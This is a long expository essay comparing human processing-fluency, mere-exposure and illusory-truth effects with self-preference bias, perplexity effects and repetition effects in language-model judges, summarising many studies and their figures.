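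Experiments with things people dislike should show whether easy processing itself increases liking, but their results conflict. Some researchers found that repetition made people like unpleasant items more, and others found that it made people like them less. Reber and colleagues explain this with the example of a blurred picture of a rotting carcass. Each viewing makes the picture easier to take in, which is pleasant, but also makes the carcass clearer, which is unpleasant. This explanation is plausible, but unless researchers can measure the two influences separately, it makes the fluency account compatible with either result. One attempt to do so supports the fluency account. Jamin Halberstadt asked people to compare negative objects with one another, and they rated typical guns as more attractive than unusual ones.

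Amplification doesn't easily explain why people like neutral objects more when they are easier to process, since there is little feeling to amplify. In the second facial-muscle study, the drawings that people saw most briefly got an average rating of 2.45, almost exactly the middle of the scale, and longer viewing still raised ratings. The same studies also fit poorly with uncertainty reduction, because people's cheek muscles became more active but their brow muscles did not relax. But a line drawing of a house gives people little reason to be wary, so uncertainty reduction may explain more about how they react to strangers or unfamiliar sounds.

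Mrkva and Van Boven found evidence for salience by varying how often other images appeared. They showed some images nine times, among others that appeared either more or less often. People liked the images shown nine times more when the others were rarer. Relative frequency affected liking, but the absolute number of exposures had no significant effect. Salience also had a larger role in their statistical models than either fluency or wariness.

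Salience would explain Bornstein's finding that exposure had an effect when many items appeared in the same series but no significant effect when people saw only one. But Montoya and colleagues found that liking rose and fell under both arrangements, which weakens the case for salience. Salience also does not easily explain the contour experiments, where every picture appeared equally often. It probably explains part of the mere exposure effect, and ease of processing probably has a separate effect.

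Liking may also depend on what people do with an item while they see it. In the six experiments in *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli*, people's liking for repeated letters, invented words and abstract images increased more when they mentally rehearsed them. Rehearsal might make the items easier to process. But people who rehearse an item have an obvious explanation for that ease, so on the discounting view they should like it less.

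### The failure of the hard-to-read font

The best-known replication failure in fluency research concerns the idea that if easy material encourages quick, intuitive answers, difficult material might make people think harder. In 2007 Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues gave 40 Princeton students three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs ten.

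When the puzzles were printed clearly, 90% of the students made at least one mistake, compared with 35% when they were printed in a small gray font that was hard to read. The result became famous, partly because it suggested that teachers could improve students' reasoning simply by making tests harder to read.

*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined the original data with 16 attempts to repeat the experiment, involving more than 7,000 people in all. The hard-to-read font made no difference to how many puzzles people solved. The researchers also found no benefit for people of higher or lower ability, or when the test was given on paper or in a laboratory.

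The difficult fonts slowed people down slightly, so they did make reading harder, but the extra effort did not improve people's reasoning. Showing that a text takes more or less effort to read is therefore not enough to show that the effort affects judgments about it.

The link between ease and liking rests on other experiments, so this doesn't refute it. There is far more evidence for mere exposure than there ever was for the font effect. The claim that ease feels pleasant is less secure, because the facial-muscle studies had even fewer participants than the original font experiment. A successful large replication of those studies would strengthen the fluency account more than another demonstration that people prefer clear pictures.

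### What a machine counterpart would need

The explanation for why people like what is familiar has four parts, and a machine's preference for familiar text could count as the same effect only if all four applied to it.

For the analogy with processing fluency to hold, the machine would have to process some inputs more easily than others, as people recognize a picture faster after seeing a matching contour. The difference has to lie in how the machine handles the input.

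For the analogy to hold, something inside the machine would have to register the effort it takes to process a text and be available when the machine makes a judgment. People seem to combine ease from several stages of perception into one impression. In an experiment by Rolf Reber and two colleagues, higher contrast helped people detect a word and a more readable font helped them identify it, and both made reading feel easier. A machine might process some texts more easily without having any internal signal of that ease.

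Low effort would have to act as a positive signal and raise the machine's evaluations. If it only made the machine's answers stronger, the effect would be amplification. The two-way questions from the human experiments can distinguish the two. If low effort raises evaluations, the machine should rate the easier text as better when asked which is better, and as less bad when asked about faults.

Misattribution would require the model to treat the signal as evidence about the text when it came from something else, such as earlier exposure. Researchers test for this in people by offering another explanation for their feelings and seeing whether the preference shrinks, as it did for people who thought the music was affecting them.

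A machine could prefer easy texts without having any of these properties. If people rewarded it during training for choosing clear, conventional prose, it could learn to choose such prose regardless of how much effort the text required.

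## Whether low perplexity does for models what ease does for people

Text has low perplexity for a language model when the model assigns it high probability, as it usually does with its own writing. If models rate low-perplexity text higher, much as people prefer pictures that are easy to process, familiarity could explain self-preference and perhaps the broader preference for machine-written text. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) proposed this explanation for self-preference in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. Later experiments support part of it, but they leave open whether anything inside a model affects its ratings the way ease affects people's preferences.

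### The first evidence for familiarity

Wataoka and colleagues used 33,000 dialogues from Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask a question, see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Eight models judged the same pairs of answers in both orders. They were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and six small open models, including Vicuna and Koala. Each had also written some of the answers.

The researchers defined a judge's bias by how often it agreed with people in two situations:

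bias = P(judge picks its own answer, when people preferred that answer) − P(judge picks the other answer, when people preferred the other)

A judge that agrees with people equally often in both situations has a bias of 0. GPT-4 had the highest score, which comes from these counts:

| | GPT-4 picked its own answer | GPT-4 picked the other answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People preferred GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 |
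| People preferred the other answer | 160 | 118 |

When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed with them in 1,852 of 1,960 cases, a rate of 0.945. When they preferred the other answer, it agreed in 118 of 278 cases, a rate of 0.425. The difference is 0.520.

This formula can make a fair judge look biased if people sometimes pick the worse answer. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 950 of 1,000 pairs, and people pick the worse answer a tenth of the time. They will prefer GPT-4's answer in 860 pairs and the other answer in 140. A judge that always picks the better answer will match their choice in 855 of the 860 pairs but only 45 of the 140, so the formula gives it a bias score of 0.67. A score of 0.52 is therefore not enough to show that GPT-4 favors its own answers, though it may well do so.

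To test for familiarity, Wataoka and colleagues calculated each judge's perplexity on both answers in a pair and sorted the pairs into bins by the difference. Within each bin, they compared how often the judge chose the first answer with how often people did. If familiarity sways the judge more than people, the judge's choices should change more from bin to bin than people's do.

Four of the six open judges favored low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. So did several Llama models that the researchers tested later. For most of the judges, perplexity had much the same influence whether or not the pair included the judge's own answer. For every judge, its own answers had lower average perplexity than other models' answers. The researchers concluded that self-preference may simply be a preference for familiar text.

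The analysis left out GPT-4, the most biased judge, because the researchers could not obtain its perplexities. Another judge, oasst-pythia-12b, fits the familiarity explanation badly. It rewarded low perplexity more than people did and assigned lower perplexity to its own answers than to others, so familiarity should have led it to overrate its own answers, but it slightly underrated them.

### Comparing texts that are equally predictable

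If familiarity fully explains self-preference, a judge should stop favoring its own text when the alternative is just as predictable. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, checked this on computer programs and medical answers. Judges decided whether each program would pass a particular test, and the researchers ran the test to find the correct answer. They then divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passed its own failing programs by the rate at which it wrongly passed failing programs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

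Among the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable, the ratio was 1.48 for programs and 1.03 for medical answers. Judges therefore still favored their own programs when perplexity was roughly matched. The match was only rough because a judge's own programs may have been the most predictable ones even within that quarter. The other quarters contained too few of the judges' own outputs for a reliable comparison. As with GPT-4 earlier, the most extreme judge was missing. This was GPT-5, which had a ratio of about 20 on code but was left out because the perplexity analysis covered only open models.

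Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, tested whether perplexity explains why many judges favor answers in English. Their judges were told to disregard language and chose between a right and a wrong answer to a question, sometimes in different languages. The difference in log perplexity correlated with the judge's preference at only about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge leaned further toward an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese than when both were in English.

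These results probably understate the influence of perplexity. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rephrase the answers in the judge's own style before measuring perplexity, and they acknowledge that this left some noise. Perplexity is also hard to compare across languages, because models tend to split Yoruba words into more and smaller tokens than English words, which changes the perplexity per token regardless of how familiar the language is.

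The familiarity explanation had more support in a study of related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) judge answers from all four, but never their own. A judge from a strong family may look biased just because other models in that family write good answers, so the researchers kept the answers fixed and compared judges. On average, a family's answers did 6.7 percentage points better with a judge from that family than with judges from the other three.

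The judges could also predict answers from their own model family more easily, with an average surprisal of 0.69 per token, compared with 1.38 for other answers (perplexities of about 2 and 4). When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to a statistical model that already controlled for quality and length, the coefficient for belonging to the same family fell by 61%.

This does not mean familiarity causes 61% of the bias. Some other property could make an answer more predictable to a judge and also lead the judge to rate it higher. Awuni and colleagues say that a direct test would change how predictable a text is while keeping its quality the same.

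An experiment by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, comes close to testing this. They had another model rewrite both answers in a pair in the same style, with little change to their meaning. Compared with the verdicts of stronger models, Llama-3.1-8B overrated its own answers by 18.7 percentage points before the rewriting and by 7.2 points after it. Rewriting probably made the judge's own answers less familiar to it, but it also removed clues that the judge could have used to recognize its own work. The researchers did not measure perplexity.

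### Guessing and self-recognition

Some apparent self-preference may be guesswork. A judge that could not solve a problem often cannot tell a right solution from a wrong one, so it will sometimes choose its own wrong solution by chance. Dani Roytburg and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. In cases where the judge's own answer was worse than the alternative, they measured the probability the judge gave to choosing it. They then replaced that answer with another model's poor answer and measured again. They counted as self-preference only the extra probability the judge gave to its own answer.

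On one set of math problems, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 33%. It gave other models' wrong answers slightly more, so its apparent self-preference disappeared. Across 37,448 comparisons, only about a tenth of the measured self-preference exceeded the control, though this share tended to be higher for larger models. On the same math problems, Qwen2.5 72B favored its own wrong answers over other wrong answers by 20 percentage points, but it had made only 20 mistakes to test.

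This control is better at ruling out a preference for the judge's own work than a preference for familiar text. Another model's wrong answer may be just as predictable to the judge, especially if both models make the same mistake. A judge that favors predictable text would then favor either answer, and the control would not detect it. But guessing is a simpler explanation for the same votes. The bias measure on which GPT-4 scored 0.52 also had no such control.

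Self-recognition is the main alternative to familiarity as an explanation for whatever bias remains. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that models prefer their own writing because they recognize it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarize news articles. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time when shown it beside one by a person or another model. After training on summaries of 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 identified theirs more than 90% of the time. The better a model became at recognizing its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

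The training itself might have caused both changes, so the researchers trained other copies of the models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. These copies showed the same relationship between recognition and preference. This would be expected if recognition drives preference, but it doesn't rule out a common cause. For example, training for recognition also made the models more confident in their choices between summaries, which could have raised both scores.

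The summary experiments also had no independent measure of quality. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated them with GPT-5 as the standard of quality and added their control, the self-preference reversed. GPT-4 was 18 to 23 percentage points more likely to choose another model's inferior summary than an inferior one of its own.

Newer evidence gives more support to the idea that self-recognition drives self-preference. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open models whether they had written each program. A judge's self-preference ratio was 1.88 for programs it correctly claimed as its own and 0.72 for those it failed to claim, so it was harsher on the unclaimed programs than on those of unrelated models. But a judge may claim a program because it thinks the program is good, in which case its high opinion would explain the recognition rather than result from it.

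Familiarity and recognition could also be two steps in one process. If you find an unsigned note and every phrase sounds like you, you may conclude that you wrote it. A model might likewise identify its own text by how predictable the text is. Panickssery and colleagues argue similarly that if a model recognizes its writing by its length, then length is part of how recognition works rather than an alternative to it. Comparing texts at equal perplexity could therefore also remove some of the recognition. Neither familiarity nor recognition explains every bias in LLM judges, since Chae and colleagues found that labels change scores even when the items stay the same.

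### Predictability and reading time in people

Predictable words are easier for people to read. In an example from *Causality and signalling of garden-path sentences*, people read "shark" faster after "The coast guard had warned that someone had seen a" than after "The zoo keeper explained that the lifespan of a".

In 2013, Nathaniel Smith and Roger Levy found that reading time increases in proportion to a word's surprisal. Readers therefore slow down about as much when a word's probability falls from 50% to 5% as when it falls from 5% to 0.5%. *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time* mostly confirmed this across several datasets and language models. The data do not fit a linear relationship between reading time and probability, in which people would take almost as long over a word with a 2% chance as over one that was nearly impossible.

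This relationship connects reading time to perplexity. Suppose a reader spends a fixed time *a* on every word, plus *b* for each unit of surprisal. Perplexity is the exponential of average surprisal, so for a whole text:

average time per word = a + b × ln(perplexity)

For people, perplexity from a suitable language model is a reasonable measure of one kind of processing ease. Doubling a text's perplexity should add the same amount of reading time per word, whatever the starting perplexity.

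According to surprisal theory, which *Cognitive Processes of Probabilistic Prediction in Reading* describes, a reader holds many expectations at once about how a text will continue. She revises them with each new word, and the less she expected the word, the more she revises them. Under standard assumptions, the size of this revision equals the word's surprisal.

The effect on reading time is consistent but small. *OneStop*, a dataset of eye movements from 360 people, shows it in three measures of how long readers look at a word. In *Executive resources shape the impact of language predictability across the adult lifespan*, reading time rose by about 2.1% for each standard deviation of surprisal. The increase was smaller when people did a memory task at the same time, which suggests that prediction itself takes some mental effort.

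These studies measured how quickly people read, not how much they liked the text, so they support only the first step of the analogy. Reading can take more effort without changing people's judgments, as with the hard-to-read font.

Better language models do not always give better estimates of human reading effort. *A study on surprisal and semantic relatedness for eye-tracking data prediction* describes earlier research in which models with lower perplexity matched reading times more closely. But in 2023, Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that as larger transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots, grew and predicted text better, their surprisal matched human reading times less well. This is partly because large models have learned from so much text that they can predict names and other rare words that still slow people down.

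This result means that a text can be easy for a model to predict and hard for a person to read, so a researcher cannot use a large model's perplexity to measure ease for both. It does not refute the analogy, because what is familiar should depend on what each reader has read.

### Transformers do not work harder on surprising words

A standard transformer passes every token through the same number of layers and does the same calculations, whether the token was almost certain or very unlikely. Later tokens need somewhat more computation because the model relates them to everything that came before, but the amount doesn't depend on how predictable they are. When a model judges a finished text, it can process all the tokens in parallel, so it doesn't slow down at a surprising word as a person would.

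One minor exception is that a rare word often consists of several tokens and therefore takes more computation than a common one. But "shark" has the same number of tokens in the coast guard's sentence as in the zoo keeper's, although people find it easier in the first. Another is that some chatbots write predictable passages faster, because a small model drafts them and a larger one checks the draft. This has little bearing on how a judge reads an answer that someone else has supplied.

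Perplexity measures how far a text departs from a model's predictions, not how much computation the model uses to process it. People usually work harder on text they didn't expect, because revising an expectation takes time. A transformer can predict a text badly without using any more computation. This difference rules out the simplest version of the analogy, in which a model acting as a judge rates a text higher because the text took less computation.

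The analogy could still hold in a different form if a model keeps an internal record of how well a text matched its predictions and uses it when judging quality. That record could act as a sign of ease, even though the model does no less work on predictable text than on other text.

### Possible signals of ease inside a model

One candidate for a model's counterpart to ease is the judge's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its verdict, but this concerns the decision rather than the reading. A judge can be very confident that a smoothly written answer is wrong. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, judges were about as uncertain when a pair included their own poor answer as when it included another model's. If they felt any special ease in reading their own writing, it did not make their verdicts more certain.

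The model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a text, are more promising. At each token, a transformer calculates what is likely to come next, and it can draw on most of those calculations when it processes the next token. It therefore has the information needed to compare its prediction with the actual token. Training might lead it to represent the difference, which would be an internal counterpart to perplexity.

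Chen and colleagues examined one aspect of this processing, attention, the weight a model gives to earlier tokens. They compared the basic version of Llama-3.1-8B with the version trained as a chatbot. Each version gave more attention to its own answers than the other version gave to those same answers. This could contribute to self-preference, but attention doesn't measure ease, since a model might give a passage more weight because it is important, odd or hard to interpret.

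Even if the judge's activations record how predictable a text is, the judge might not use that record in its rating. To test this, researchers would have to change the record while leaving the text alone and see whether the rating changed. They would also need to check that the intervention had not altered how good the text seemed to the judge in other ways.

Written reasoning, however, varies in length. Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer and can write more when a problem is difficult. A judge might need fewer steps for a familiar text and treat the short reasoning as a sign that nothing is wrong. To test this, researchers could measure how much a judge writes about texts of equal quality, then lengthen or shorten its reasoning without adding new arguments.

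Pombal and colleagues varied how much reasoning GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when judging whether answers had followed simple instructions, such as avoiding commas. Claude's self-preference ratio rose from 1.56 at the low setting to 1.63 at the high one, and GPT-5's fell from 1.71 to 1.60, but both differences are well within the margin of error. More reasoning did not remove the bias. However, the researchers set the amount of effort themselves, and a test of fluency would have to look at how much effort each text requires.

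People can often say whether a text was easy to read, but it is unclear whether models have similar access to their own probabilities. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025), Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald asked 21 open models questions about grammar and likely next words, then compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model. The answers seem to have come from general knowledge of language rather than from access to the model's own probabilities.

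Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, found some evidence that models have access to their own surprisal in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He inserted an out-of-place word into a Claude model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Claude usually answered that the word was an accident. When he also added the word's concept to the model's earlier activations, Claude more often accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore seems to depend partly on whether the word matched what it had been about to say, which is similar to checking the word's surprisal. But the models he tested showed such abilities unreliably, and a single strange word is much easier to detect than a small difference between two well-written answers.

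A signal that a model can't report might still affect its judgments, just as contours that people never noticed affected how much they liked pictures. A model's inability to report how predictable it finds a text is therefore weak evidence that predictability has no influence. That inability matters more for whether the model could discount the influence on request.

### How training could produce the same pattern

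A model acting as a judge could favor low-perplexity text without using predictability at all. Developers usually train chatbots by having people or other AI models compare answers, then making the preferred kind of answer more likely. This training can also teach the model what graders consider good. When the model later acts as a judge, it may therefore give high ratings to the same kind of text that training has made predictable to it.

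Wataoka and colleagues give an example that fits this explanation. A user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5's answer just listed some, while GPT-4's began with a statement that it couldn't see the user's surroundings. The human voter preferred GPT-3.5's answer, but GPT-4 preferred its own. If GPT-4's training had rewarded it for stating its limits, it would assign such an opening both a high probability and a high rating. The researchers themselves suggest that advanced models may favor answers that follow their learned policies.

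A common form of preference training makes the connection exact, at least in theory. Each possible answer gets a *reward*, a number for how much the graders like it. The training increases the average reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. In the ideal result, for each possible answer to a prompt:

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Here β determines how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities of all possible answers add up to one. Taking the negative logarithm gives:

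new surprisal = starting surprisal − reward / β + ln Z

A higher reward therefore means lower surprisal. Suppose two answers of the same length were equally likely before training, one has a reward 0.2 higher, and β is 0.1. After training, the better answer's total surprisal will be 2 units lower than the other's, making it about seven times as likely. The model's perplexities would then correlate with the graders' preferences, even though the graders never saw the perplexities. They would also correlate with the preferences of a judge that had learned the graders' taste.

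Real training only approximates this result, and the starting probabilities still matter, so an answer can be predictable because it is common and dull. But the formula shows why a correlation between low perplexity and high ratings is weak evidence for a fluency effect. In the human experiments, researchers could choose which words or pictures to make familiar, so people's existing taste could not explain the results. The studies of perplexity and judging mostly rely on the familiarity each model already has from training.

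AI graders could spread the pattern from one model to another. If a developer trains a new model to write answers that an older model scores highly, those answers may also become more predictable to the older model. Training on another model's writing could have a similar effect. Vicuna's developers, for instance, trained it on people's conversations with ChatGPT, so text that was predictable to Vicuna resembled the work of a stronger model, whose writing many people would also have preferred.

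Preference training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues found self-preference in models that had not yet gone through it. In one comparison, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B overrated its own answers by 25.6 percentage points, while the chatbot version overrated its own by only 0.2. Ordinary training on text might already lead models to associate common wording with quality, since careful writing follows many conventions. But the base version is a poor judge, so some of its apparent bias may come from guessing, which Roytburg and colleagues found in other models.

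Chen and colleagues also trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on the same conversations. These models overrated their own answers by 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 6.1 and 7.6 points for the companies' own chatbot versions, which had learned from different data. This smaller bias could mean either that shared training gave the models a shared taste or that it made each model's writing more familiar to the other.

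Researchers could separate the effect of predictability from learned taste by making texts familiar to a model without rewarding them. They could train two copies of a model to predict different sets of mediocre answers, with no ratings attached, and then have both copies judge all the answers. Each answer would be familiar to one copy and new to the other, much as Zajonc varied which invented words each participant saw often. If each copy rated its familiar answers higher, predictability probably influenced its judgment. If perplexity fell but the ratings stayed the same, the earlier correlations would more likely reflect learned taste. The researchers would still need to rule out that the training had taught each copy to treat its set as examples of good answers.

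## Repeated statements: do they seem truer to people and to models?

Repeating a statement in a prompt makes it more predictable to a language model without changing its wording. Psychologists have used repetition since the 1970s to test whether familiar statements seem truer to people, and researchers have now run nearly the same experiment on both people and language models.

### How repetition affects people

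Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked college students in three sessions, two weeks apart, how sure they were that each of 60 statements was true or false. Twenty statements appeared in all three sessions, and the other forty were new each time. All were plausible but obscure. One false statement, which *That’s just like, your opinion, man* quotes, was that divorce exists only in technically advanced societies. On a seven-point scale, the average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then to 4.7, while ratings of the others stayed about the same. Ratings rose for both true and false repeated statements.

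Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues (2010), in *The truth about the truth*, pooled 51 studies of whether repetition makes statements seem truer. Truth ratings rose by 0.39 standard deviations between a statement's first rating and its second, and repeated statements scored about 0.5 standard deviations higher than new ones in the same session. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, later pooled 182 studies of 31,184 people. Small studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some negative results were never published. After a correction for this, the effect was 0.37 standard deviations, enough for a typical repeated statement to seem truer than about 64% of new ones.

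Repetition raises a statement's perceived truth most at the second encounter. EBSCO's *Illusory truth effect* describes a 2020 study with up to 27 repetitions, in which later encounters added little. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.41 for ordinary statements but only 0.17 for news headlines. The effect fell to 0.10 when people had to judge a statement's truth the first time they saw it.

Repetition might make a claim more believable because people vaguely remember it and assume that they read it somewhere reliable. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz tested ease of reading without repetition by varying color contrast. They showed people short statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance, and the hard-to-read ones true about as often as chance. Nobody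 had seen the statements earlier in the experiment, so ease of reading alone seems to have made the difference. But there is much less evidence for this effect than for the effect of repetition.

### People who know better

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made false statements seem truer even to people who showed in a later quiz that they knew the right answer. One of the statements was that a sari is the short plaid skirt worn by Scots. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition has this effect only when people don't know the answer.

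Fazio and colleagues also compared two mathematical models of how people decide whether a statement is true. In one, a person consults her knowledge first and relies on how easy the statement is to process only if she finds nothing. In the other, she may rely on that ease without consulting her knowledge. The second model fit the data better, so they concluded that people sometimes neglect what they know.

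*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) disputes that conclusion. The researchers found a redundancy in the knowledge-first model and revised the model, partly by allowing people to recognize truths more easily than falsehoods. The revised model and the ease-first model fit seven existing datasets about equally well. The researchers then ran an experiment with 198 people that included very implausible statements. Repetition had an effect of 0.37 on true statements, 0.25 on plausible false ones and 0.17 on implausible ones. The knowledge-first model fit these results well, while the ease-first model fit them badly.

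In a second experiment, with 126 students, the knowledge-first model again did better but did not fit well. Helpful hints about the right answer did not reduce the effect of repetition. Knowledge therefore seems to limit the effect more than Fazio and colleagues thought, without removing it.

### When ease is a good guide to truth

Trusting familiar statements can be sensible. The question of Australia's capital has one right answer and many wrong ones, so people who get it wrong will often give different answers. If most speakers also try to be accurate, a person will encounter each true statement more often than each false one.

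Suppose that half of the claims a person might have to judge are true, and that she has already heard 60% of the true ones but only 20% of the false ones. If a claim is familiar, then:

P(true | familiar) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

Suppose a person who knows nothing about the subjects can be right 70% of the time by calling every familiar claim true and every unfamiliar one false. An experimenter removes this link between familiarity and truth by repeating true and false statements equally often. Familiarity then no longer helps people tell which statements are true, but they go on using it.

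Ease of processing can also be informative when it doesn't come from repetition. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out that a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one and may deserve a higher rating. It is a mistake to give the same credit to ease that comes from repetition or color contrast.

If people have learned from experience that easily processed statements tend to be true, different experience should teach them the opposite. Christian Unkelbach tested this in 2007 with a training phase in which the easy statements tended to be false and the difficult ones true. Afterwards, people judged easy statements less true than difficult ones, and repeated statements less true than new ones.

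On the main account of the mere exposure effect, people like things that are easy to process because ease itself is pleasant, but ease has no such fixed meaning when people judge truth. A language model might learn to connect repetition with truth, without any counterpart to pleasure, if the claims that recur in its training text are mostly true.

Unkelbach also helped develop a rival explanation, the *referential theory*. On this view, a statement seems true when it activates many ideas in memory that fit together, and repetition strengthens the links between those ideas. Ye and colleagues treat the theory as compatible with the fluency account. The referential theory may be easier to apply to models because it requires associations between concepts but no feeling of ease.

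### The first test on a language model

Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, gave the same test to 1,000 people and 1,000 simulated participants, each a separate run of text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. The researchers wrote 100 new statements, ranging from plausible ("Death Metal is very popular in Finland") to absurd.

Each participant rated 32 statements in the first round and 32 in the second, half of which were repeated from the first. For each statement, the researchers asked for a rating of its truth, interest, importance or sentiment (how sad or cheerful it was). GPT-3 retained nothing between requests, so the second prompt began with a recap of the first round, including its ratings.

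Repetition raised later truth ratings for both people and GPT-3 when the first round had asked about something other than truth. For a statement in the middle of the six-point scale, the rise was 0.26 points for people and 0.54 for GPT-3. Neither gave repeated statements significantly higher ratings for interest, sentiment or importance. When both rounds asked about truth, repetition had no significant effect on either.

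GPT-3 therefore responded to repetition as people do, and the same condition removed the effect in both. The second match is less impressive than it looks because the recap showed GPT-3 its own earlier truth rating, which it could have copied. Ye and colleagues suggest that some people also try to remember their first answer, but GPT-3 had its answer in the prompt and didn't need to remember it.

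GPT-3 and people also differed greatly in ways the averages don't show. GPT-3 gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" the highest possible truth rating, while people gave it 2.0. The effect of repetition also varied more from statement to statement in GPT-3 than in people.

The ratings fit at least two of the explanations that Griffin and colleagues considered. GPT-3's internal activity might contain cues that it had processed a statement before, and these might make it more likely to answer "true", much as ease of processing does in people. Or GPT-3 might have learned from its training text that people tend to believe claims they hear often, and reproduced that pattern.

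### Four small models and a news feed

*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, September 2026) reported a larger test with the same 100 statements. It used four models that are small by current standards: GPT-5-nano and small versions of Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1.

The researchers told each model to act as a user of Twitter/X. They showed it five feeds of four posts each, and it could repost, comment on or ignore each post. One statement appeared in every feed, and the other 15 posts appeared once each. In the same conversation, the model then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7.

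Each run asked about only one of the four qualities that Griffin and colleagues had used. For each statement and quality, the researchers tried ten sets of surrounding posts and ran each set three times. They tested the three open models at two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, and GPT-5-nano at one. These seven combinations of model and temperature produced 336,000 ratings. Temperature did not affect the results.

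This is how much higher or lower the models rated repeated statements than new ones, on average:

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

All of Gemma's ratings rose with repetition, but truth rose the most, so Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows a genuine illusory truth effect. Qwen's ratings also all rose, but importance rose more than truth, and they attribute this to mere exposure. Llama rated repeated statements slightly truer but less important, interesting and cheerful. GPT-5-nano's ratings of truth and importance didn't change significantly, and it rated repeated statements a little less interesting and cheerful.

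The evidence that Gemma's effect is specific to truth is weaker than the averages suggest. The researchers also estimated how the effect depends on a statement's rating when it is new:

repeated rating = new rating + offset + tilt × (new rating − 4)

The offset is the rise for a statement in the middle of the scale, and the tilt shows how the rise changes for statements above or below it. For truth at the higher temperature, Gemma's offset was 0.87 and its tilt was −0.37. A statement that Gemma rated 2 when new would get about 3.6 after repetition, while one rated 6 would get about 6.1. The offset for importance was almost the same, at 0.88. Truth ratings may have risen more on average partly because of where the statements started on each scale.

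None of the four models closely reproduced the human pattern. People in Griffin and colleagues' experiment rated repeated statements higher only for truth, whereas Gemma and Qwen rated them higher for every quality they rated. "Mere exposure" is a loose name for Qwen's pattern, because that effect concerns liking and the models weren't asked what they liked. Qwen may just give higher numbers to anything it has seen before.

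The news feed could also raise ratings in two ways besides familiarity. First, many people may be sharing a claim that keeps appearing in a feed, and a reader could reasonably take that as weak evidence for it. Second, the models reacted to the claim before rating it, and a model that has reposted a claim may rate it higher because that is consistent with the repost. In a sample conversation, the model ignored a post about women with unusual color vision three times, reposted it twice and then rated it "possibly true". Researchers could check whether reposting affects ratings by comparing runs with and without a repost.

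Differences between the sets of surrounding posts accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, as much as differences between the statements. Repetition, the choice of model and the quality being rated together explained only 6.4%. The average effects are precise because there were so many ratings, but they are of little use for predicting how a model will judge one claim in one conversation.

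These results help show whether low perplexity by itself raises a model's ratings. Once a statement has appeared in a prompt, a transformer can usually predict most of it from the earlier copy. The repeated statements were therefore almost certainly more predictable than the new ones to all four models, although the researchers didn't measure this. Only Gemma and Qwen rated them much truer, so predictability works as a sign of truth in only some models, if any.

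### Repetition in a prompt and frequency in training

A statement can become familiar to a model in two ways. Repeating it in a prompt changes the model's activations, but only while the text remains in context. If the statement appears often in the training data, it changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay the same across conversations.

Griffin and colleagues considered making statements familiar to GPT-3 by training it on them. They decided against this because testing it would then resemble asking people about facts they had learned at school. Repeating a statement in the prompt is closer to the laboratory experiments, where people have recently seen the statement a few times under the experimenter's control.

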